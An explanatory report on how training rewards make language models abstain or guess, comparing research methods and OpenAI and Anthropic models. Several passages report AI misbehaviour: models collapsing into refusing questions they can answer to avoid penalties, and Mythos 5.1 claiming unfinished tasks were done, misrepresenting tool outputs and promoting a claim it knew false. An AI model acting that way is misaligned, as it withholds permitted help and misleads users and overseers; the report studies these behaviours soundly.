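Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, but its pull back towards the old behaviour fades as the model stops answering. The reward's push fades too, because both are proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when s is 50% and about 0.01 when s is 1%.

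Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 questions it could usually answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal only from the hard training questions, and the model kept answering. All three repetitions gave the same result.

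The collapse is easy to miss on a training chart because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 more, and then recovered on many of the questions. A lab that stopped training earlier would have seen no sign that the model could recover.

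### Three attempted repairs

KARL's fix is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the group of answers sampled for the same question. A wrong answer always gets −1. An abstention also gets −1 if at least one answer in the group is right, but +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a reward for right answers only, which keeps groups without any right answers from dominating. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

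On Natural Questions, Llama's right answers rose from 39 to 43 per 100 and its wrong answers fell from 55 to 17. The plain ternary reward gave 35 right and 12 wrong. Both parts of the first stage matter. When Gao and colleagues used only the reward for right answers in that stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

KARL doesn't aim for a fixed confidence threshold, though. If a model has a one-in-four chance of getting a question right, a group of eight attempts has a 90% chance of containing a right answer. When it does, KARL penalises abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer, which encourages the model to answer questions it will usually get wrong. By the researchers' own reliability score, KARL beat every other method in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. By net score, it beat the plain ternary reward in seven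 combinations but did worse for Qwen on Natural Questions, with 2 points against 7.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the ternary reward and adjust only the advantage of abstentions. If a share p of the attempted answers in a group is right, TIAR adds 1 − 2p to that advantage. This encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. The researchers make the change after normalisation because raising the abstention reward also raises the group's average, which weakens the signal for rare right answers. When they tried changing the reward directly, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

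TIAR did better than the plain ternary reward on only 17 of the 31 AbstentionBench datasets, and the two had almost identical accuracy. These results come from one training run of 20 steps. Using 0.3 times the standard adjustment did worse than using either none or all of it, which is easier to explain by variation between runs than by the method. TIAR also doesn't fix the collapse. In the group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, p is zero, so TIAR raises the abstention's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65.

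The fix from Che and colleagues is the most convincing in principle because it removes abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and give a confidence score with each answer. As in RLCR, the reward combines correctness with the accuracy of that score. The developer applies a confidence threshold only after training, so the model can't get reward by abstaining.

The weight on correctness matters because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could score better by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence than by giving an answer with a 30% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight than the confidence score removes this incentive. RLCR weights the two equally, which is enough except when the chance of being right is close to zero.

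When correctness counted double, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of the test questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the questions with 94% accuracy in a single run. A small classifier estimated each model's confidence from its internal activity. The researchers didn't test whether a model could learn to state its confidence reliably in words, which a chatbot would probably need to do.

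The original TruthRL runs didn't collapse, even though they used the reward that failed in KARL's tests. Che and colleagues suggest that answering all of TruthRL's training questions wouldn't have lost points because the questions were easy enough, perhaps thanks to the retrieved documents. TruthRL's penalty was also 1, so the distortion that replaces every penalty with 1 made no difference. If they are right, the training questions can matter as much as the reward.

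### Does learned abstention carry over?

Models that learn to abstain also do so on questions they didn't train on. When Llama answered Natural Questions without documents, it gave 49 wrong answers per 100 before training on CRAG and 31 after, while its right answers stayed at 44. On school mathematics, the TruthRL model abstained on only 3% of the problems, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 85%. Mohamadi and colleagues found that abstention learned from one set of medical questions carried over to another.

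Abstention can also spread to tasks where it does harm. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on Natural Questions with the plain ternary reward, its wrong answers to biomedical questions fell from 44 to 4 per 100, but its right answers also fell, from 56 to 39. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model abstained 28% of the time and its accuracy fell from 64% to 53%. With KARL, accuracy was 58% on the biomedical questions and nearly 63% on the reasoning tasks. A lab that rewards abstention on factual questions therefore needs to test its model on reasoning tasks as well.

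TruthRL also helps larger models, but by less. On CRAG with documents, it cut wrong answers from 45 to 22 per 100 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 27 to 18 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters went from 26 to 17 wrong answers per 100 on CRAG, while its accuracy across all four question sets stayed at 51%.

Wei and colleagues describe that 70-billion-parameter Llama model as competitive with GPT-5. On average, Llama gave 21 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 gave 28, but GPT-5 also gave more right answers, 65 to Llama's 51, so its net score was higher. Ternary training had made Llama more likely to abstain but had not raised its knowledge to GPT-5's level.

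### How far this applies to frontier models

Unlike leaderboards, these experiments can show cause and effect. They started from the same model, changed one number in the reward and got very different abstention rates. In the CRAG test, changing that number cut Llama's hallucination rate from 64% to 32%, a drop about as large as many of the gaps between labs on AA-Omniscience. Different reward settings would therefore be enough to produce large gaps between models with similar knowledge.

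The exact relationship between reward and abstention probably doesn't transfer to frontier models. Most of the models studied had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each on one kind of question, sometimes for very few steps. A frontier lab trains one model on many kinds of task, and rewarding only correct answers in mathematics and programming would work against abstention the model learned on other tasks. The share of training questions that reward abstaining may matter as much as *a* and λ. Shi and colleagues reversed the fall in Qwen2.5-7B's abstention by making only 10% of the training problems unanswerable.

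Total collapse is unlikely to reach the public, because a lab would notice a flagship model that declined every question. But the conditions for it aren't unusual. Collapse requires that a model lose points by answering everything. When AA-Omniscience launched, all but three of the 36 models scored below zero, so most of them would have met this requirement if trained on similar questions with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. More accurate models are at less risk, unless the lab picks harder questions or a higher penalty.

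A collapse limited to a few subjects, like the one in Yue and Vance's experiment with an overly strict grader, would be harder to spot. A poor grader can also make a model abstain on almost everything. When Wei and colleagues replaced their AI grader with a simple rule-based check, the model learned to abstain on about 96% of the questions, although the rewards were still +1, 0 and −1. So even if a lab published its three reward values, outsiders would also need to know its grader, training questions and starting model to predict how often its model abstains.

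## What has OpenAI published about its training, and how have its models changed?

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and a system card for each major model, which reports the results of its own tests. It doesn't publish the reward values, graders or training questions that would let outsiders predict how often its models abstain. The Spec sets a goal that OpenAI's models have often missed. The test results are more useful, and a comparison of two small models comes close to isolating the tendency to abstain.

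### What the Model Spec asks of an unsure model

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model with no leading guess should say something like "I don't know". If its guess has a decent chance of being wrong, it should add "I think" or "it might be". It should express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and be more explicit when an error could cause serious harm. By default, it shouldn't state its confidence as a percentage.

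Some of OpenAI's examples concern MD5 hashes, 32-character codes that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model that has memorised it should give it. Few people have published the hash of "gremlin", and a guess has practically no chance of being right, so the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. OpenAI counts even a hedged guess as a violation. It also counts it as a violation if a model dismisses a competition mathematics problem as too hard. If the model tries several approaches and admits that they failed, OpenAI marks it down only for "minor issues".

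OpenAI's ranking orders the outcomes but doesn't specify the gaps between them, so it doesn't set a confidence threshold for answering. Suppose a hedged right answer scores 0.8 and no answer scores 0. If a hedged wrong answer scores −0.2, a hedged guess is worthwhile when it has more than a 20% chance of being right. If a hedged wrong answer scores −3.2, the threshold is 80%. Both sets of scores fit the ranking, but they would produce models with very different abstention rates.

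In one narrow case, OpenAI wants a model to pretend not to know something. If a user tries to confirm that certain chemicals make a weapon, an open refusal would reveal the answer, so the model should reply that it isn't aware of any such use. A benchmark would count this refusal as an abstention. OpenAI expects such prompts to be extremely rare in normal use, so they shouldn't affect published abstention rates much.

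### Did the 2026 revisions change this?

OpenAI revised the Spec twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August version clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October the company reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this value includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about.

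The October reorganisation of the Model Spec probably changed little about how a model should respond when it doesn't know an answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The comparison has 16 headings, on subjects such as flattery, lying and the use of context, and none is about factual uncertainty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision mainly as a way to improve models' judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover.

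How closely the models follow the Spec matters more than its wording. The October 2025 version ranks "no answer" above any wrong answer. GPT-5.5 came out six months later, and on the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to get right, it still gave a wrong answer 86% of the time. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

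*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to measure how closely models follow its Model Spec. It tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. That is fewer than three conversations per point on average, so very few of them can concern obscure facts. GPT-4o complied in 72% of responses, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader. GPT-5's 89% is compatible with its 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, because a model can follow most of the Spec and still guess when it doesn't know something.

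### What the system cards leave out

The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that both models hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures. On this test, o1 got 47% right and had a hallucination rate of 16%, compared with 59% and 33% for o3, and 36% and 48% for o4-mini. These hallucination rates seem to be shares of all questions, unlike those from Artificial Analysis. If so, o1 left about 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones, and that it needed more research to understand why.

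By 2026, when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI was describing its training in very general terms. The company says it filtered diverse data and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. It says it also taught the model the Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples. OpenAI doesn't specify whether those examples included questions the model couldn't answer, how it rewarded the model for abstaining, or how much of the training data concerned factual recall. The section on hallucinations describes only how OpenAI tested the model.

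In the card, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes that ranged from the mix of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't assume that everything new in Astra's behaviour came from post-training.

### Two small models with nearly the same accuracy

Kalai and colleagues published the clearest contrast between two OpenAI models, both small reasoning models released about four months apart in 2025. The models answered SimpleQA's short factual questions. The table adds rates calculated from those results. It also includes the proportion of wrong claims each model made when writing biographies, taken from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.

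| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, SimpleQA | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong, SimpleQA | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained, SimpleQA | 1% | 52% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 24% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis formula) | 99% | 33% |
| Wrong claims in biographies, without search | 37.7% | 3.7% |
| Wrong claims in biographies, with search | 5.1% | 1.0% |

The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 2 fewer right ones. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, as defined earlier, o4-mini is the better choice only when *k* is below about 0.04. o4-mini would still rank higher on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

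A difference in knowledge can't explain this contrast. GPT-5 mini, the newer model, may even know slightly more than its accuracy suggests, since it probably knew the answers to some of the questions it declined. In the SimpleQA experiment published in *Nature*, it almost stopped abstaining when told that only correct answers counted. About 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave by default. So the model had mostly declined questions it was likely to get wrong, and a short instruction was enough to make it guess like o4-mini.

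That makes post-training by far the most likely cause. A model that almost completely stops abstaining when the prompt changes has learned when to abstain, and pretraining does little to teach that. Rewards alone could have been enough, since the ternary reward that Wei and colleagues used to train Qwen2.5-7B had a similar effect, with far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer right ones.

The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training caused the difference. OpenAI could have rewarded abstention, penalised errors, added fine-tuning examples of saying "I don't know", or trained the small model to imitate a larger one that abstains more often. It may also have used different base models for the two, and it hasn't published the size of either.

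The change also didn't affect all GPT-5 models equally. On the closed-book FACTS questions, GPT-5 mini abstained about five times as often as the full GPT-5. This could happen even if OpenAI trained both with the same rewards, because a smaller model is unsure of more answers and would fall below the same confidence threshold more often. But the gap is large enough that one model's abstention rate shouldn't be taken to represent the whole GPT-5 family.

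### A recovery as well as an improvement

In the biography results, GPT-5's progress looks smaller when it is compared with GPT-4o rather than o3. Without search, 24.2% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 3.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The rate was 5.6% for GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, and 6.9% for GPT-5 without reasoning. Two other tests, which ask for long answers about concepts and objects, show the same pattern. On questions about objects, 7.9% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 1.1% for GPT-4o.

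Much of GPT-5's improvement over o3 therefore seems to undo a problem that o3 and o4-mini introduced. This fits the experiments on open models, in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made models abstain less. But GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, and OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so that training doesn't have to cause this problem.

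A model can lower its percentage by making fewer claims, and the Model Spec encourages models to omit inessential details they aren't sure of. The published chart doesn't show how many claims each model made, so GPT-5's biographies may have been more accurate, shorter, or both.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

The system card showed gains for GPT-5 that did not appear on AA-Omniscience, where its hallucination rate was 81%. GPT-5.1 guessed less, but OpenAI's flagship in April 2026, GPT-5.5, guessed more again, with a rate of 86% on the leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues.

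The number of wrong answers still fell from 49 per 100 questions with GPT-5 to 37 with GPT-5.5, entirely because the newer model knew more. If GPT-5.5 had kept GPT-5's guessing rate of 81%, it would have given about 35 wrong answers. Its greater knowledge therefore prevented about 14 errors, while its slightly stronger tendency to guess added about 2.

The behaviour itself changed with GPT-6 Astra. Its hallucination rate was at most 60%, and it gave at least 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.5. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so it gained at most 8 right answers per 100. At least about half of the drop in wrong answers therefore came from giving no full answer where GPT-5.5 would have given a wrong one. The Arctic science test showed a larger change in the same direction. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra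 abstained most of the time.

Astra's release shows that OpenAI can make a flagship model much more cautious within a few months, but it doesn't show how OpenAI did this. The simplest explanation would be a change in the reward for abstaining. The new pretraining data could also have contributed, for instance by making the model better at recognising unfamiliar subjects. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November 2026, and it is too early to say whether the caution has lasted.

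### Why OpenAI's own figures tell a different story

OpenAI also measures errors on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. Aigazine reports these results from the GPT-5.2 system card:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Responses with a major error fell by 34% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but by only 21% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5. An OpenAI employee wrote on Hacker News that results on an internal test kept improving through GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but gave no figures.

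The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and the error rate in ordinary use have moved in opposite directions twice. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the AA-Omniscience rate fell while errors on ChatGPT-like prompts rose. By GPT-5.5, the AA-Omniscience rate had risen to 86%, while OpenAI reported fewer errors in ordinary use.

Both can be true because the two rates divide errors by different totals. AA-Omniscience divides by the questions a model fails to answer correctly, whereas OpenAI divides by all the claims a model makes. In a hypothetical day of conversations that requires 1,000 facts, an older model gets 970 right and makes up 15 of the other 30, so about 1.5% of its claims are wrong. A newer model gets 990 right and makes up 8 of the other 10, so about 0.8% are wrong. The newer model makes up 80% of the facts it doesn't get right, compared with 50% for the older one, yet users see about half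 as many errors.

The prompts differ as well. AA-Omniscience consists of difficult expert questions without search, where a habit of guessing causes the most errors. People often ask ChatGPT about things the model knows well or can look up. A model that guesses recklessly from memory can still do fairly well with search. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 and its predecessors, search cut o4-mini's rate of wrong claims in biographies from 37.7% to 5.1% and narrowed its gap with GPT-5-thinking-mini from 34 points to about 4.

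Differences in abstention are also harder to see in long answers than in short ones. A model writing a biography can leave out a doubtful birthplace without saying so, but if the user asks only for the birthplace, it has to answer or say it doesn't know. Without search, GPT-5's full and mini reasoning versions both got 3.7% of their biographical claims wrong, even though the mini version abstained far more often on FACTS.

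OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a harder set of prompts, taken from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set are much higher than in normal use. A model could improve on this test by knowing more, checking its answer or abstaining, and the two published measures don't distinguish between these.

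OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "Internal hallucination benchmark". The scores appear among the alignment results, and they match the accompanying text, which describes a threefold fall in false claims about the model's own capabilities. The benchmark therefore seems to measure whether a model claims to have tools or abilities it lacks, and has little bearing on whether it makes up facts about the world.

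OpenAI also has a commercial reason to limit how often ChatGPT says "I don't know". When it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI advertised more accurate answers and fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the changes to user feedback. Removing needless caveats is an improvement, and some of the dead ends were probably policy refusals. But users who don't know the answer can't easily tell a needless "I'm not sure" from a justified one, so training on complaints about both could make a model less willing to admit ignorance. GPT-5.3 Instant is a fast chat model, and OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows whether the same feedback shaped GPT-5.5, which came out seven weeks later.

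## What has Anthropic published about its training, and how have its models changed?

Anthropic says it trains Claude to decline to answer when it isn't confident, but like OpenAI it doesn't publish its rewards, graders or training questions. Its researchers have traced the internal process that determines whether one Claude model answers or declines, which helps explain why a model that can abstain still makes things up. Claude models were known for their caution until early 2026. The most capable ones have since answered more freely and made more factual errors than Claude Opus 4.8, although Anthropic's stated values haven't obviously changed.

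### What the constitution asks of an unsure model

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz reproduces the passage on honesty in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The passage lists "calibrated" among the properties Claude should have, meaning that Claude should admit uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Both a needless "I'm not sure" and a guess stated with confidence therefore go against the constitution.

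Unlike OpenAI's Model Spec, the constitution doesn't rank right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and it sets no confidence threshold for answering. Suppose Claude is 30% sure that Toots Thielemans played harmonica on the *Rockford Files* theme. Claude could say that it doesn't know, or that Thielemans might have played it but this is mostly a guess. Both replies are honest about Claude's confidence, but the first would score zero on AA-Omniscience and the second would probably count as an error. A model could therefore follow the constitution closely and have either a low or a high hallucination rate.

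Other parts of the constitution discourage caution. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an unhelpful response as having a downside, and saying "I don't know" is usually less helpful than a good guess. The constitution mostly leaves Claude to judge how to balance caution and helpfulness.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, is more specific. According to the card, Anthropic trains Claude to answer when it is confident that it knows the answer, "to decline to answer when it is not confident", and to avoid inventing facts or sources. This is direct evidence that Anthropic trains for abstention. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide such evidence for OpenAI. But "confident" could mean 51% or 95% sure, and the reward experiments on open models showed that the choice of threshold can greatly change how often a model abstains.

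### How Anthropic uses the document in training

Claude generates much of the training material based on the constitution. Anthropic says this material includes texts that help a model understand the document, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. A developer can train a reward model on these rankings, just as it can on human raters' choices. The method grew out of Constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic has used since 2023 in which a model compares responses against written principles.

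This method is better for teaching a model tone than for teaching it the limits of its knowledge. A model that ranks two responses can easily detect that one sounds overconfident, but it can't detect that an obscure date is wrong unless it has learned the date or looks it up. Yue and Vance's judge had the same weakness when it lacked reference answers. Anthropic could avoid the problem by using questions with known answers, and the June card's wording suggests that it does something like this, but this is a guess.

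The system cards describe post-training as a whole in a single sentence. According to the June card, the model underwent "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to align its behaviour with the constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, replaced "substantial" with "rigorous". Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found no meaningful differences in the training section of the November card either. Both earlier cards also mention that paid crowd workers help through "preference selection", so human comparisons still play some part. If those workers favour confident answers, as raters in several studies did, their choices would work against the constitution's guidance on uncertainty. Outsiders don't know how much weight Anthropic gives to the workers' choices and how much to the constitution.

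### How a Claude model comes to say "I can't answer"

Anthropic researchers were studying whether models know what they know as early as 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. They asked a model to propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True". They also trained a model to predict, before proposing any answer, whether it would get a question right. Both estimates helped predict whether the model was right. The second partly carried over to unfamiliar kinds of question, but was less well calibrated on them. It also rose when the prompt included a document that contained the answer.

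These models could therefore estimate their own knowledge fairly well, but ordinary training did little to make them act on the estimate. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a mechanism that links such an estimate to a model's behaviour, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, out of features, which are patterns of internal activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as a particular name. Then they mapped which features strengthen or weaken which others, and checked the map by turning features up or down in the real model.

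When a user asks which sport a person plays, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about. Declining is the default.
2. If the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones.
3. Along a separate path, his name activates features related to basketball. With the default suppressed, the model answers "basketball".
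4. If the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, the "known answer" features stay quiet. Features for unfamiliar names reinforce the default, and the model replies that it can't find a record of him.

This mechanism can fail because the model recognises a name and recalls facts about it through different paths. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features and also activated features related to neural networks, which led to a plausible title. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined to answer.

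When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess. When they turned those features down during the question about Karpathy, the model became less likely to give the false title and more likely to apologise. These results are much stronger evidence that the features affect the model's answers than a correlation between internal activity and behaviour would be.

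This evidence comes from a handful of prompts and one small model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The latest Claude models may use a different mechanism, or a more elaborate one that checks for the specific fact.

### Does chat training create the signal or reuse it?

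A few months earlier, Javier Ferrando and colleagues had found a similar signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some internal features responded to known entities and others to unknown ones, and the same features did so in all four categories.

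The researchers found these features in the base model, before any chat training, but the same features also controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Amplifying an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline nearly every question, including ones about familiar entities, while amplifying a "known" feature made it invent facts about entities it had not encountered in training. The most natural explanation is that the model learns to recognize familiar names during pretraining, and chat training then connects this recognition to whether it says "I don't know".

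If this holds more widely, two labs could start with similar base models and get very different abstention rates, depending on how strongly their post-training links unfamiliar subjects to abstaining. It would also explain why small changes to a reward can change abstention so quickly, since the base model would already carry information about which subjects are unfamiliar and training wouldn't have to add it.

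Familiarity with a subject doesn't reliably show whether a model can answer many of the questions on AA-Omniscience, though. A model may be familiar with coal coke without having learned its heating value, and the mechanism found in Claude 3.5 Haiku should lead it to confabulate in such a case. To abstain well on expert questions, a model would need to estimate whether it knows the particular fact, much as Kadavath and colleagues trained models to do.

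### From Claude 2.1 to Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in November 2023 and advertised it as more willing to decline to answer. The company said the model made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 on a set of difficult factual questions. It graded wrong claims, such as naming Montero as Bolivia's fifth most populous city, separately from admissions of uncertainty, and Claude 2.1 was much more likely to admit uncertainty. Anthropic said Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, gave about twice as many right answers as Claude 2.1 on hard open-ended questions, and fewer wrong ones.

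The Claude models continued this pattern, with low hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience launched. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate on SimpleQA when told to guess, which showed that its caution wasn't just due to a lack of knowledge.

Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with other Claude models on four closed-book tests: AA-Omniscience, SimpleQA Verified, an internal set of hard questions called 100Q-Hard, and ECLeKTic, a Google test in twelve languages. Opus 4.8's net score improved mainly because it abstained when it was unsure. It had the lowest share of wrong answers in the group on three of the four tests.

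Opus 4.8 also did best on a test of invented subjects. Anthropic asked about each one directly ("Does X exist?") and indirectly (for example, "How is X usually applied?"). A model passed only if it rejected the premise both times. The indirect question is harder because it assumes X is real. This result suggests that Opus 4.8's caution comes partly from an ability to notice when a subject doesn't exist, and not only from a habit of declining obscure questions.

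### The Mythos models answer more often

Anthropic's next gain on factual questions came instead from a model with much more knowledge than the Opus models of the time. This was Mythos Preview, an early version of the company's most capable model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its test results, reports 60.1% accuracy on 100Q-Hard, against 41% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions with the same weights: Fable, which is generally available, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is limited to approved users.

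Mythos 5's net score was higher than every earlier Claude model's on 100Q-Hard and AA-Omniscience, and about level with Mythos Preview's on the other two tests. Anthropic attributes the gains to more right answers, whereas Opus 4.8's gains came from abstaining. Mythos 5's share of wrong answers was similar to Mythos Preview's and higher than Opus 4.8's on three of the four tests.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for both accuracy and net score, but had only the fifteenth-lowest hallucination rate.

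In September, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the usual scale, which is slightly below Mythos 5 but within the error bars. Because the net score is the difference between right and wrong answers, a lower score means that wrong answers increased by at least as much as right ones. At most about half of the additional answers were therefore right, allowing for some measurement error.

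Answers that are as likely to be right as wrong barely change the net score. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the change made Mythos 5.1 a slightly worse source than its predecessor on this test, though Anthropic considered the model much better at other kinds of work.

Mythos's score of 57 isn't comparable to Fable 5.1's 46 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, even though the two models have the same weights. Anthropic used only the public questions, which models are more likely to have seen in training and which Artificial Analysis removed from the current version of its benchmark. Fable's safeguards also divert some questions to weaker models. The score of 57 is most useful for comparing Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same way.

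For Mythos 5, Anthropic published results from four closed-book tests, including one in several languages, but the section on factual hallucinations for Mythos 5.1 covers only AA-Omniscience. The September results there don't show whether Mythos 5.1 also became less willing to abstain on simpler questions or in other languages.

### Fewer hallucinations of other kinds

The same September card also reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates less than earlier models, but this finding comes from a different test, an automated audit in which other models put Claude through about 4,100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5.1 was less likely to misrepresent files, tool outputs or earlier messages, and less likely to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't. These errors involve information the model has been given or work it has just done, so a model can make fewer of them while becoming more willing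 to guess a date from memory.

The MASK test measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than every other Claude model released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt told it to promote a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, it often complied because it judged the request low-harm, even though its reasoning identified the claim as false. This is a kind of dishonesty but not confabulation, because the model had the right answer. Training Claude to refuse such requests wouldn't necessarily make it abstain more often on questions it can't answer.

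Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. The system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with it. The model tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This finding concerns scientific judgment rather than recall, so it doesn't indicate that Fable 5.2 guesses at facts more than Fable 5.1 did. But it does show that a model with excellent knowledge can still badly misjudge the value of an idea.

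### Do Anthropic's values explain its results?

Anthropic's emphasis on honesty probably explains part of Claude's earlier caution. The company had rewarded admissions of uncertainty in its own tests since at least 2023, says it trains Claude to decline, and accepted the lower accuracy that came with Opus 4.5's caution.

The constitution is much less useful for predicting what any particular model will do. Anthropic intended both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to have the values in its constitution, yet Mythos 5.1 abstained less. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also came out after the constitution, and they improved their net scores in opposite ways. The constitution is general enough to be consistent with all of these results. Its standard is accurately expressed confidence, and a test that accepts only short answers can't show whether a model would have added "but I'm not sure" in a normal conversation.

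In June, Anthropic measured how well its models follow its constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 set up about 1,000 conversations designed to test specific parts of the document, then graded them on 15 qualities, including honesty, which covers calibration. Mythos 5 scored best, or statistically tied for best, on all 15. But Opus 4.8, which was also in the comparison, gave fewer wrong answers than Mythos 5 on three of the four factual tests. A model can therefore get high marks for honesty from an AI grader and still confabulate more than another model. The conversations were synthetic, and the grader may have lacked the information needed to detect invented details.

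Greater knowledge may itself have made the newer models more likely to give a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". If a model answers whenever it recognises the subject of a question, as Claude 3.5 Haiku often seemed to, it will answer wrongly when it recognises the subject but lacks the fact. The results of Claude 4.5 Haiku and Fable 5.1 on the first version of AA-Omniscience are consistent with this. They gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but Fable answered far more questions correctly. Its wrong answers were therefore a much larger share of the questions it didn't get right, which made its hallucination rate much higher.

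That comparison doesn't prove the familiarity explanation, since many other rules for when to answer would give the same totals. It also doesn't mean that a knowledgeable model has to behave this way. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1, so it must use something better than familiarity or have a much higher threshold for answering. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 also gives fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 and has a slightly higher net score, so more cautious training was evidently still possible after Fable 5.1.

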